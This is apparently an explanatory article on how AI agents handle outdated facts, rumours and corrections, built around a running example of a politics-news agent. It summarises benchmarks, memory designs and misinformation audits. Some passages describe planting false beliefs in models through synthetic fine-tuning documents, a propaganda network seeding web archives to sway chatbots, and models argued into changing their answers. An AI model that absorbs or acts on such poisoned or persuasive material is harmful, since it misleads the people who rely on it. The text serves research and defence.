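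The old name may also survive in the agent's notes. If the agent saved "Hartog is finance minister" on day 1 and "Maas is finance minister" on day 9, a search for "finance minister" matches both notes about equally well. Murshed (2026) measured this effect in *StaleBench* using facts from the public database Wikidata that had changed at least once, such as an athlete's team or a head of government. On 468 questions about the present, search by embedding similarity ranked an outdated version first 53 per cent of the time.

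Web search can return old articles. A page from day 3 that names Hartog stays online after day 9 and may rank above the announcement. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) describes a real case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro was preparing to recommend the hot-rod builder Ed Iskenderian as a guest curator and searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025". All five results described his 103rd and 104th birthday celebrations, but he had died on 4 February 2026.

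Finally, an agent may base a plan on an old fact without stating it. Suppose a member asks for a programme for a conference on pensions, and the agent proposes that Hartog open it because a finance minister would draw the press. The request doesn't mention the minister, and the programme may never state that Hartog holds the post, so nothing in the wording prompts anyone to check whether Hartog still does.

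### How quickly facts expire

Suppose that facts of one kind, such as who holds a ministerial post, change on average every four years at a constant rate. The rate λ is then 0.25 per year, and the probability that a fact is still true after t years is

P(t) = e^(−λt)

After six months λt is 0.125, so the chance that a fact still holds is e^(−0.125), or about 0.88. That may be tolerable for a single fact, but a briefing that relies on 20 such facts will contain two to three stale ones on average (20 × 0.12). If the facts change independently, the chance that all 20 still hold is e^(−2.5), or about 8 per cent.

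| Age of the facts | One fact still true | Stale facts expected among 20 | Chance that all 20 hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 6 months | 88% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 13 months | 76% | 4.7 | 0.4% |

Thirteen months is a realistic age. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with a reported cutoff of January 2025.

The calculation assumes a constant rate of departure, although more ministers leave after elections. It also treats each departure as independent, although ministers leave in groups. If all 20 posts changed hands only when the whole government fell, the chance that every fact was still correct after six months would be 88 per cent instead of 8, but otherwise all 20 would be wrong. The average number of stale facts would stay the same.

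### Finding a change when asked, and looking for it unprompted

Unstated assumptions are hard to test because a question that mentions the changed fact alerts the agent to it. Phukan and colleagues wrote two questions about each event, one direct and one indirect. One pair concerns the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026. The direct question asks whether he is alive. The indirect question asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to an anthology on programming languages, for which Hoare used to be an obvious choice. An agent passes if it doesn't propose him for future work. Other pairs concern people who have left office. For example, Anne Hidalgo could no longer sign a pledge on behalf of Paris after she ceased to be its mayor on 28 March 2026.

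The events were 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, later than any cutoff the models' developers had reported. Because a model might leave Hoare out by luck, the researchers first put each indirect question to it three times with search switched off. They kept the question only if the model recommended the person every time. They then switched search on and tested eight models on up to 200 pairs of each type, at low and high reasoning effort. Six models ran in their developers' own harnesses, and all eight ran in a shared harness that logged every search. At high effort, the percentages of right answers were:

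| Model | Deaths, asked directly | Deaths, unprompted | Offices, asked directly | Offices, unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (shared harness) | 100.0 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
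| Kimi K2.6 (shared harness) | 100.0 | 78.5 | 100.0 | 87.0 |

In the developers' own harnesses, the median gap between direct and indirect questions was 27.5 points for deaths and 15.0 for offices. At low effort, the gap was 40.5 points for deaths and 18.7 for offices.

Most of the gap arose because the models often did not search for whether someone had died. According to the search logs, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths came after no search at all or after searches about other parts of the request. Claude Opus 4.7 skipped searching on 68 per cent of these questions at low effort and 23 per cent at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right nearly 80 per cent of the time at either setting. GPT-5.4's accuracy in the shared harness rose from 35.5 to 94.5 per cent when higher effort led it to search more, with a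 median of 16 queries per question. Models were more likely to check who held an office than whether someone had died, perhaps because officeholders change routinely.

The shared harness included the date, each model's cutoff, and an instruction to search whenever a fact might have changed, but this was not enough to prevent stale answers. Finding the news did not always help either. GLM-5.1 retrieved an article reporting the death of the quarterback Craig Morton and still recommended him.

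The researchers kept only questions that each model reliably got wrong without search, so these scores don't measure how often users get stale advice. For Claude Opus 4.7, they kept 935 of 10,390 candidate questions about deaths. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and GPT-5.4's results suggest that much of the gap comes from how models use search, which developers can change.

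### Why a live feed does not cure staleness

An agent that reads the news every hour receives the announcement about Maas without searching for it, but its note about Hartog stays the same unless it notices that the two are connected. It must also revise what it inferred from the old fact. If it advised members on day 3 to stress rural jobs in their letters because Hartog represents a farming district, that advice also became outdated on day 9, and the agent won't learn this from any article.

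Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, tested how well models track changes in text that arrives in pieces of about 2,000 tokens. They asked the same questions after every piece, and the right answer changed an average of 4.7 times per question. About 1,200 questions were about synthetic stories, and 870 multiple-choice questions were about 39 novels. In the basic setting, the 14 models had all the text so far in context, up to their length limits, but averaged only 39.4 per cent on the stories and 57.5 per cent on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the stories, with 66.3 per cent. On the novels it scored 75.5 per cent, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

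Accuracy was lowest where answers changed most often. A closer analysis of six combinations of model and reasoning setting found that models switched at once to a new right answer only 38 per cent of the time, and switched to a wrong answer 32 per cent of the time when the right one had not changed. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 tended to change their answers too often, while Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without step-by-step reasoning tended to keep old ones. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed far fewer changes altogether, but was slightly more likely to be distracted from a right answer it had already found. Some right answers also came late. Accuracy fell towards the end of the stories, where the evidence usually appears only once, so a model that misses a change does not catch it later.

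Memory systems did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues tried three on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and none beat plain retrieval overall. The model scored 24.7 per cent on the stories with the full text in its context, and 32.4 per cent with plain retrieval of the 30 most relevant pieces. With the memory systems, it scored 31.3 per cent using MemAgent, 30.3 per cent using A-Mem and 20.8 per cent using HippoRAG2. MemAgent was slightly ahead of plain retrieval on the questions whose answers changed most often. Stronger models might make better use of such systems, but a test on one small model can't show that.

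People often imply a change without stating it. A user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the saved note about cycling no longer holds for now. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 such cases and hid the two remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. Some changes concerned the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Others followed indirectly from a different fact, as with the leg. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7. Gemini's scores depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

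| Type of question | Example | Same fact changed | Change followed indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still commute by bike? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user rides daily, plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | Suggest a commute plan for this week | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognised that a fact was out of date, but it often went along with a user who took the old fact for granted. Some of the answers counted as correct are debatable. In one case, a scorpion in the user's boot and relentless dry heat are treated as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, though a holiday would explain both.

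Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. After the new remark, LightMem retrieved the old entry in 60.5 per cent of cases, but flagged only 3.3 per cent of those entries as needing an update. Their own prototype, CUPMem, selects old notes to retire as soon as new evidence arrives, and also searches notes on related areas of the user's life. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from rejecting outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests, it scored only 32 and 43 per cent.

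In the 1970s, AI researchers developed truth maintenance systems, which record the premises behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when a premise fails. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to agents' notes. When Maas replaces Hartog, such a system would mark the note about Hartog as superseded and flag the linked advice about rural jobs for checking. In a test with 300 questions, removing the flagging step raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The test also supplied the links, whereas a deployed agent would have to record them itself as it wrote its notes.

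### Dating notes and letting them expire

The simplest precaution is to date every note. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two sets of dates, one for when the fact was true in the world and one for when the agent's memory held it. A new fact closes the old entry instead of overwriting it. The politics agent's entries on day 19 would be:

| Note | True from | True until | Recorded | Closed |
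|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartog is finance minister | Before day 1 | Day 9 | Day 1 | Day 9 |
| Maas is finance minister | Day 9 | – | Day 9 | – |
| Maas has resigned | Never | Never | Day 16 | Day 19 |

These dates distinguish a fact that expired from a claim that was always false. They also let a person reconstruct why the agent sent a particular letter on day 17.

Dates help only if the harness uses them. When Murshed reordered the two closest notes by date, the current version came first for 92.5 per cent of questions, up from 46.4 per cent. The top five notes still included both current and outdated versions for 97 per cent of questions, and a model that reads both can choose the wrong one. In one comparison, two methods ranked the same note first for every question, but only one had removed the outdated versions. When the notes showed no dates, the method that had removed them gave answers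 that were 29.5 points more accurate with one model and 65.6 points more accurate with another.

Stating the order explicitly doesn't fully solve this. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements, always including the newest fact, and told them that higher numbers were newer. Replacing one irrelevant statement with the outdated version of that fact cut accuracy from 100 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Many of the "new" facts were invented and contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the errors may partly come from conflicting knowledge in the models' weights. The politics agent has the same problem because its weights also contain "Hartog".

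Splitting the work into two steps can help. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), a model first lists the candidate facts, and a separate step then chooses among them using an explicit rule. This raised accuracy on single changed facts by 10.8 points on average. It did not help on LongMemEval, a test of conversational memory, so the benefit may be limited to facts with explicit version numbers.

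To retire old versions, the harness has to recognise that two notes describe the same fact, and similarity is a poor guide. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between a fact and its contradiction, and 0.80 between a fact and a rewording. Yadav's company makes a memory product that instead retires a note when a newer one gives a different value for the same subject and relation. In small tests with uniform sentences, this cut stale answers from 15–40 per cent to 0–3 per cent. News reports are less uniform. In Murshed's test, a method that matched full names ranked the current fact first for 97.2 per cent of questions when every note used the full name, but for only 16.9 per cent when later notes used short forms such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Matching names approximately when the question came in reached 83.1 per cent.

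All these methods need a newer note. An expiry time is meant for the case where news of a change never reaches the agent. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, have a language model estimate how perishable each note is when the agent saves it. The note's value then falls with age:

U = V · e^(−π · age / τ)

V is the starting value, π the perishability between 0 and 1, and τ the period over which the note should be useful. The formula has the same form as the expiry calculation, with π/τ as the rate. Notes need separate rates because a single rate would either discount a note about a person's profession too soon or keep one about this morning's meeting room too long. The system beat the memory product Mem0 by 2.66 points on a test about the order of events in long narratives. Its advantage narrowed with stronger models and reversed on tests in which new facts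 replace old ones, possibly because a note can become outdated before its value has fallen much. On day 9, the note about Hartog is eight days old, and at one change every four years it would have lost about half a per cent of its value.

Deleting notes that look outdated is risky. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) labelled notes as current or outdated and removed the outdated ones before a model answered. With perfect labels, accuracy rose by 19 to 23 points across three models. When Vinayaka replaced half the labels at random, accuracy fell by about 18 points. Losing a current fact did more harm than keeping an old one. At a 20 per cent error rate, filtering raised accuracy by 18.0 points if the errors only kept outdated notes, but by 4.7 points if they only removed current ones. Keeping every note and showing the model the labels also lowered accuracy when the labels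 were unreliable. It is therefore safer for an agent to check a note that looks outdated than to delete it.

### Checking and retraining

The most thorough remedy would be to check every fact behind an answer. Phukan and colleagues expect this to help but to scale badly, though they did not measure the resources it would need. The agent would first have to list its assumptions, because many are not written in the answer, such as the assumption that a recommended speaker is alive. It would then have to check each assumption for each candidate, and do the same for a replacement whenever a candidate failed. A shortlist of five people with four assumptions each needs 20 checks, and each replacement needs four more.

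Phukan and colleagues therefore propose choosing which facts to check by how likely each is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. An agent that considered only likelihood would miss most deaths, which are rare but rule a person out. The politics agent should check the minister's name before every letter, but it can check the ministry's street address less often. The evidence for selective checking is indirect. Models did better when higher effort led them to search, but the researchers did not train an agent to choose its checks.

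Even a well-chosen list covers only the assumptions the agent thinks of. In an example from Phukan and colleagues, a user asks where to go on safari next month, and the agent confirms that a famous reserve is open and recommends it, unaware that a drought has driven the animals away. It is easy to infer poor sightings from a drought, but hard to list everything that might spoil a safari. An agent that had already learned of the drought would know what to check. Phukan and colleagues see this as a second benefit of continual learning, besides correcting facts. Even incomplete knowledge can help, since a model that has learned of an upcoming election has a reason to search for who holds office.

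They also point out that training costs are spread over all users, whereas every check adds a cost. By the expiry calculation, if retraining kept the facts no more than a month old, fewer than one in 20 would be stale, compared with two or three in 20 after six months. The agent would still need to check for changes since the latest training run.

It is less clear how well retraining would work. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, weight training taught a small model few of the changed facts. Phukan and colleagues also cite two earlier benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, in which models with edited weights could recall a new fact but did not revise other facts that depended on it. A model may also fail to learn when a fact applies. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA weights for a 3-billion-parameter model and gave it the current time with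 each question. Separate experiments showed that such weights could store facts, but the model did not answer both questions correctly in any of 62 pairs, each with one question asked before a change and one asked after it.

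## When reading changes what an agent believes

Stale knowledge was once true, but an agent also reads false reports, arguments and opinions, which can change its answers and actions even when nothing in the world has changed.

### How to observe a belief

Saying that an agent believes something means only that its answers, probabilities and actions imply that it takes the thing to be true. On the evening of day 16, after the rumour that Piet Maas has resigned, a researcher could measure the politics agent's belief in three ways. She could ask whether Maas is still finance minister (a stated answer), ask how strongly the agent agrees that he is, from 0 to 100 (a degree of agreement), or have it write to the finance minister and see whose name it uses (a choice of action). The results may differ. A yes-or-no answer stays the same while the agent's confidence falls from 95 to 55 per cent, then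 changes when confidence falls another ten points. An action also depends on how harmful a mistake would be, so an agent that thinks Maas is probably still in office may hold back the letter.

A single answer is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model used these facts in related work, such as code for a smart oven, and whether it stuck to them when challenged. They also compared the model's internal activity on the false facts with its activity on true statements. A persuasive prompt and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents each made the model act on most of the false facts. When a second model argued against the facts for four turns, the model often abandoned the prompted beliefs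 but kept most of the trained ones. The trained beliefs it abandoned were flagrant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity.

A model can also go along with a claim while naming its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of the small model Qwen3-8B. When the model followed such a fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. They counted an answer as belief only if it followed the fact without naming the prompt, and by this measure the model scored 0.09 out of 1 on simple questions before extra training. Training it on documents about 10,000 other false facts raised the score to 0.86. The original habit of naming the source is better for an agent that reads the news, because readers of "According to an anonymous post, Maas has resigned" can see what the claim rests on.

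### What makes a belief reliable

A reliable belief changes when something relevant happens, as on day 9, and stays the same when the agent reads something irrelevant. It also reflects the quality of the sources, so a government announcement changes it more than an anonymous post does. The agent's confidence should match its record, so about four in five of the claims it considers 80 per cent likely should be true. The agent should also revise the belief when it receives a good correction, even if it has already acted on that belief.

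An agent can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. One that never updates its beliefs would ignore the rumour on day 16, but it would still be writing to Eva Hartog. One that accepts every new report would switch to Maas on day 9, then drop him on day 16 because of the rumour.

### An experiment on arguing and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' answers change as text builds up in the context. They asked a model a question, had it do some work that filled its context, and then asked the question again with that text still there.

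In some experiments, two models from different developers exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, with one or both trying to change the other's position. They discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which were requests that one model accepted and the other refused. Both models argued for their side in the debates, while in the persuasion condition only one tried to convince the other, using a set technique such as citing facts, appealing to values or encouraging empathy.

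In other work, without an opponent, Geng and colleagues asked the model 51 political survey questions, such as whether to support stricter gun control. They chose 14 books, speeches and other texts, half of them conservative and half progressive. In the reading condition, the model received up to 80,000 words of a text and summarised it. In the research condition, it searched the web for material about the text and wrote a report.

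Geng and colleagues measured action by asking the model what it would do in a described situation or by giving it simulated tools to use. They used a second model, GPT-5-mini, to classify which side the action favoured. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model changed sides. The persuasion figures are for arguments that cite facts.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: action | Persuasion: stated | Persuasion: action |
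|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 |

| Model | Reading: stated | Reading: action | Research: stated | Research: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
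| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

Debate changed more than half of GPT-5's stated answers, and every persuasion technique changed an even larger share. When the models read without an opponent, Grok 4 changed the most, with 27.2 per cent of its stated answers shifting. Reading moved answers towards the politics of the text, and conservative texts had a larger effect than progressive ones. Grok 4 changed 51 per cent of its answers after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and 13.7 per cent after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Geng and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' first answers, which were mostly progressive and so had more room to move in a conservative direction.

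Research changed stated answers much less than reading did, and GPT-5's answers hardly changed. The research agents tended to collect short excerpts and write short summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions, so they took in less of each work. The amount of text also mattered in the reading condition. The shift generally grew as the model read 5,000, then 20,000, then 80,000 tokens of conservative works, but with progressive works it usually appeared early or not at all. The politics agent reads 80,000 tokens in about four hours.

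### Why statements and actions moved by different amounts

Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 per cent of its statements after a debate but 40.0 per cent of its actions, while GPT-5 changed a larger share of its statements than of its actions. Geng and colleagues explain that an action reflects the demands of the task and the model's safety rules as well as its view of the question. Under persuasion, stated answers changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

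Part of the difference probably comes from the measurements. In one scenario, the model staffs a border checkpoint and handles an application with missing documents. If it refuses entry, the judge records support for stricter immigration controls, though the model may only have been following the rules about documents. Such a test can record that the model switched sides when its view of immigration hasn't changed.

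The figures for individual books strengthen this suspicion. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23 and 33 per cent of its actions after each of the 14 texts, which included works by Edmund Burke and Karl Marx. Because this rate hardly depends on the text, the changes look more like inconsistent answering than an effect of reading. Grok 4, by contrast, changed 70.3 per cent of its actions after Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative* and 10.3 per cent after *The Second Sex*. Its figures for individual books average 32.5 per cent, well above the 23.3 per cent in the summary table, so the apparent similarity between its actions after reading and after research may be an error.

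### Ordinary variation, and how long a shift lasts

A model may give different answers to the same question even if it has read nothing in between. Suppose it chooses one side 90 per cent of the time. The chance that two separate answers disagree is then

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

so 18 per cent of its answers would appear to shift for no reason. Geng and colleagues did not measure this by simply asking twice. They tested whether the share of changed answers was above zero, but that share can't be negative, so any randomness at all pushes it above zero.

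The research condition offers a rough substitute, because it used the same survey questions and its results include any random variation. GPT-5's 1.7 per cent suggests that its stated answers to these questions are very steady, in which case most of its 13.5 per cent after reading is a real effect. For Grok 4, at most about 11 of the 27 points would be noise. Random variation also wouldn't favour the politics of the text. The debate results have no such check. Geng and colleagues picked questions on which two models disagreed, and some of those disagreements may have been chance answers that would have reversed anyway. This is unlikely to explain a change in more than half of GPT-5's answers, but it may explain some of the smaller figures.

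They also asked the second question immediately, and they leave measuring how long a shift lasts to future work. In many agents the shift should end with the session, though it could survive in a note. If the agent summarises a partisan book and saves the summary, a later search may bring the book's point of view back into the context without identifying the book as its source.

### When a shift is a fault

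A change of mind may be justified by the evidence. Half of the debate questions were safety queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 often refused them and persuaded the other model that the request might be harmful. If GPT-5 then declined a request it had first accepted, the study counted this as a shift, although many people would call it an improvement. The moral dilemmas and survey questions have no agreed right answers, so a change in either direction doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned badly.

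A fault is easier to establish when the text contains no reason for the change. Geng and colleagues came close to testing this by removing the sentences in each text that were most similar to each of ten survey questions. Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading three conservative texts in full, and still changed 90 per cent when the 200 most similar sentences for each question were removed. This looks like a fault, because the general tone of a book on conservatism is poor evidence about the minimum wage. However, Grok 4 also changed 77 per cent of its answers when it read only the ten most similar sentences for each question, so the similar sentences and the rest of the text were apparently each enough to change most answers. Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, and similarity searches can miss an argument that uses different words.

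The reading task may also have encouraged the shift. The model had to summarise the parts that capture the spirit of the document, which left a summary in the author's voice just above the next question, and it may have continued in that voice. This would also be a problem for a deployed agent, since much of its work is summarising. A useful control would be to have the model summarise an equally long text on an unrelated subject. Another would be to give it the same texts in a different order, because the order in which an agent reads two books shouldn't decide its conclusion.

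### How far should a rumour move the agent?

With a factual claim, it is possible to calculate how large a shift should be. Suppose that before the rumour the agent gives a 10 per cent probability that Maas will have left office by day 16. The odds are 1 to 9. A report changes them by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(report | he resigned) / P(report | he did not resign)

If such a report is four times as likely when the minister has resigned as when he hasn't, it multiplies the odds by 4. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 31 per cent. A second report multiplies the odds by 4 again only if its author found out independently. An account that copies the first report would have copied it whether it was true or false, so the copy is equally likely in both cases and doesn't change the odds.

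| What the agent has read | Odds | Probability that Maas has resigned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Three copies of one report | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Several hundred copies would also leave the probability at 31 per cent. The newspaper's story is harder to judge. It should multiply the odds by 4 if a reporter rang the ministry, but barely change them if the reporter only rewrote the post.

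Counting copies as evidence also weakens later corrections. Suppose the correction on day 19 is 20 times as likely if Maas never resigned as if Maas did, so it divides the odds of a resignation by 20. An agent that put the probability of a resignation at 31 per cent falls to about 2 per cent. An agent that mistook three copies for independent reports and reached 88 per cent falls only to 26 per cent, and may keep treating the resignation as a real possibility. These numbers are invented. A real agent would have to estimate them as it revised its probabilities over weeks or months.

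### How often chatbots repeat false news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. For each claim, it asks a neutral question, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one designed to get around the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The table combines several of these audits with one that the US broadcaster NPR carried out with NewsGuard.

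| Month of test | Repeated the claim | No answer | Rebutted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | Over 28% | – | – |
| July 2026 (with NPR) | About 25%, counting muddled answers | – | About 75% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* attributes the rise in false answers between the two Augusts to web search. Once chatbots could search the web, they stopped declining questions about the news, and some of what they found was unreliable. The share of correct rebuttals also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent, because chatbots correctly answered many questions they had previously declined. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the use. For the politics agent, a false answer may end up in its notes, which a refusal would have left unchanged.

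The results vary too much from month to month to show a trend. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the combined rate of false claims and non-answers was 40 per cent in June 2025, 25 per cent in July and 35 per cent in August. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covers January, tested 11 chatbots on only ten claims, so a few unusually persuasive falsehoods can move the average. Scores for single chatbots are even less reliable. In August 2025 they ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for Inflection's Pi, and their spacing suggests that each was based on 30 answers.

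The most recent of these tests is also closer to ordinary use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard put 30 neutral or leading questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives to six chatbots with web access. None of the questions were malicious, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, all six pointed out that Russia, not Ukraine, had shelled it. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines.

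Some of the failed answers included a warning, but too far down to help. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A fake video had used the magazine's name. The chatbot did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. An agent that condenses such an answer to one line for its notes could easily record the claim without the caveat.

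These audits all test single chat answers. They don't measure how often an agent would save a false claim, or what it would do with that claim a week later.

### Sites that publish for machines

Some false reports may be intended for AI systems to read. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls the practice "LLM grooming", although it describes the intent only as potential in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network writes nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources. In the rumour calculation, its many sites therefore count as a few reports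 and a very large number of copies.

Such material can reach a model through web search or through training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched for it in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl adds about two billion pages a month, so these articles are a tiny fraction of it. But they concentrate on a few subjects, and could make up much of a model's training data on an obscure one.

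It is less certain that models absorb Pravda articles. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The archive had stored that article at least 17 times. But the same test recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test most Pravda articles because they are newer than the model's training data. Its statement that they will "almost certainly" skew future models is stronger than this evidence supports.

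*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed research note, offers a different explanation for the chatbots' mistakes, which is that they cite Pravda sites when there is hardly anything else to find. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, several times each and from two countries. Only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. NewsGuard had found a rate of 33 per cent a month earlier, but the researchers criticise its obscure questions and say it also counted answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Nearly all the citations in their own test came in response to very specific questions on which reputable outlets had published little, a gap they call a data void.

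The same study also measured the variation between repeated answers, which Geng and colleagues did not. Repeated answers from three of the chatbots differed on whether they supported the false claim in 3 to 4 per cent of comparisons, and those from Gemini 2.5 Flash differed in 17 per cent. An agent that asks once could therefore save a false claim that it would have rejected on a second try.

For an agent reading a live stream, the two explanations lead to much the same risk. Every breaking story begins as a data void. On the evening of day 16, the only pages about Maas's resignation repeat the report, because nobody has had time to check it. During those hours, anyone who publishes quickly and in bulk has an advantage, whether or not they aim to influence AI systems.

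### Why a correction may fail

On day 19, the newspaper's correction enters the same stream as the rumour, but in far fewer posts. An agent may never connect the correction with its own note, and publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that AI systems will use it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about circulating false claims and fake images, and some gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its findings.

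Training a model on corrections raises a different problem. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the words in its training text, and an article explaining that Maas did not resign has to mention the claim that he did. It's unclear whether a model trained on that article learns the denial or just a stronger association between Maas and resignation. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on conflicting claims favoured the more frequent claim, or the one whose source looked more trustworthy. If frequency matters more, several hundred copies of the rumour would outweigh one correction, and training on popular posts would make this worse.

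Once a false claim is in a model's weights, prompting the model to doubt it may not remove it. Slocum and colleagues told their trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, but this only slightly reduced the planted beliefs. Longer reasoning didn't help either. In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the usual advice to bake a cake at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. These results are only indirect evidence about corrections, because the documents presented the falsehood as true throughout, and a model would rarely train on 40,000 articles about one rumour.

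There is also evidence that corrections work. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. The results are compatible if a model's beliefs depend on how much of the training text rejects a claim and how clearly it does so. Until someone tests that on mixed streams of rumours and corrections, it is safer to keep recent and disputed claims in notes than to train on them. A person can delete a note, and the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted through prompts were much easier to dislodge than the trained ones.

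### Recording sources, counting origins and waiting

The easiest defence is to save the source with the claim. For day 16, the politics agent might write, "Anonymous account says Maas resigned; newspaper site repeats it, cites the account; ministry silent." When the correction arrives, the agent can find every note that relied on that account. But the record has to be accurate. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the sources they cited. An agent should save the relevant passage along with the name of the source.

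Blocking known bad sites helps less than one might expect, because an agent can still pick up content from the same source at another address. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began to use Pravda's posts on the Russian social network VK.

Counting origins is meant to deal with this. Before the agent treats two reports as separate evidence, it checks whether one cites the other, whether they share wording or a photograph, and whether both go back to the same witness. The agent can still mistake two independent reports for copies, in which case its confidence stays at 31 per cent when it should be 64. It can also mistake rewritten copies for independent reports and become too confident, and language models have made rewriting very easy.

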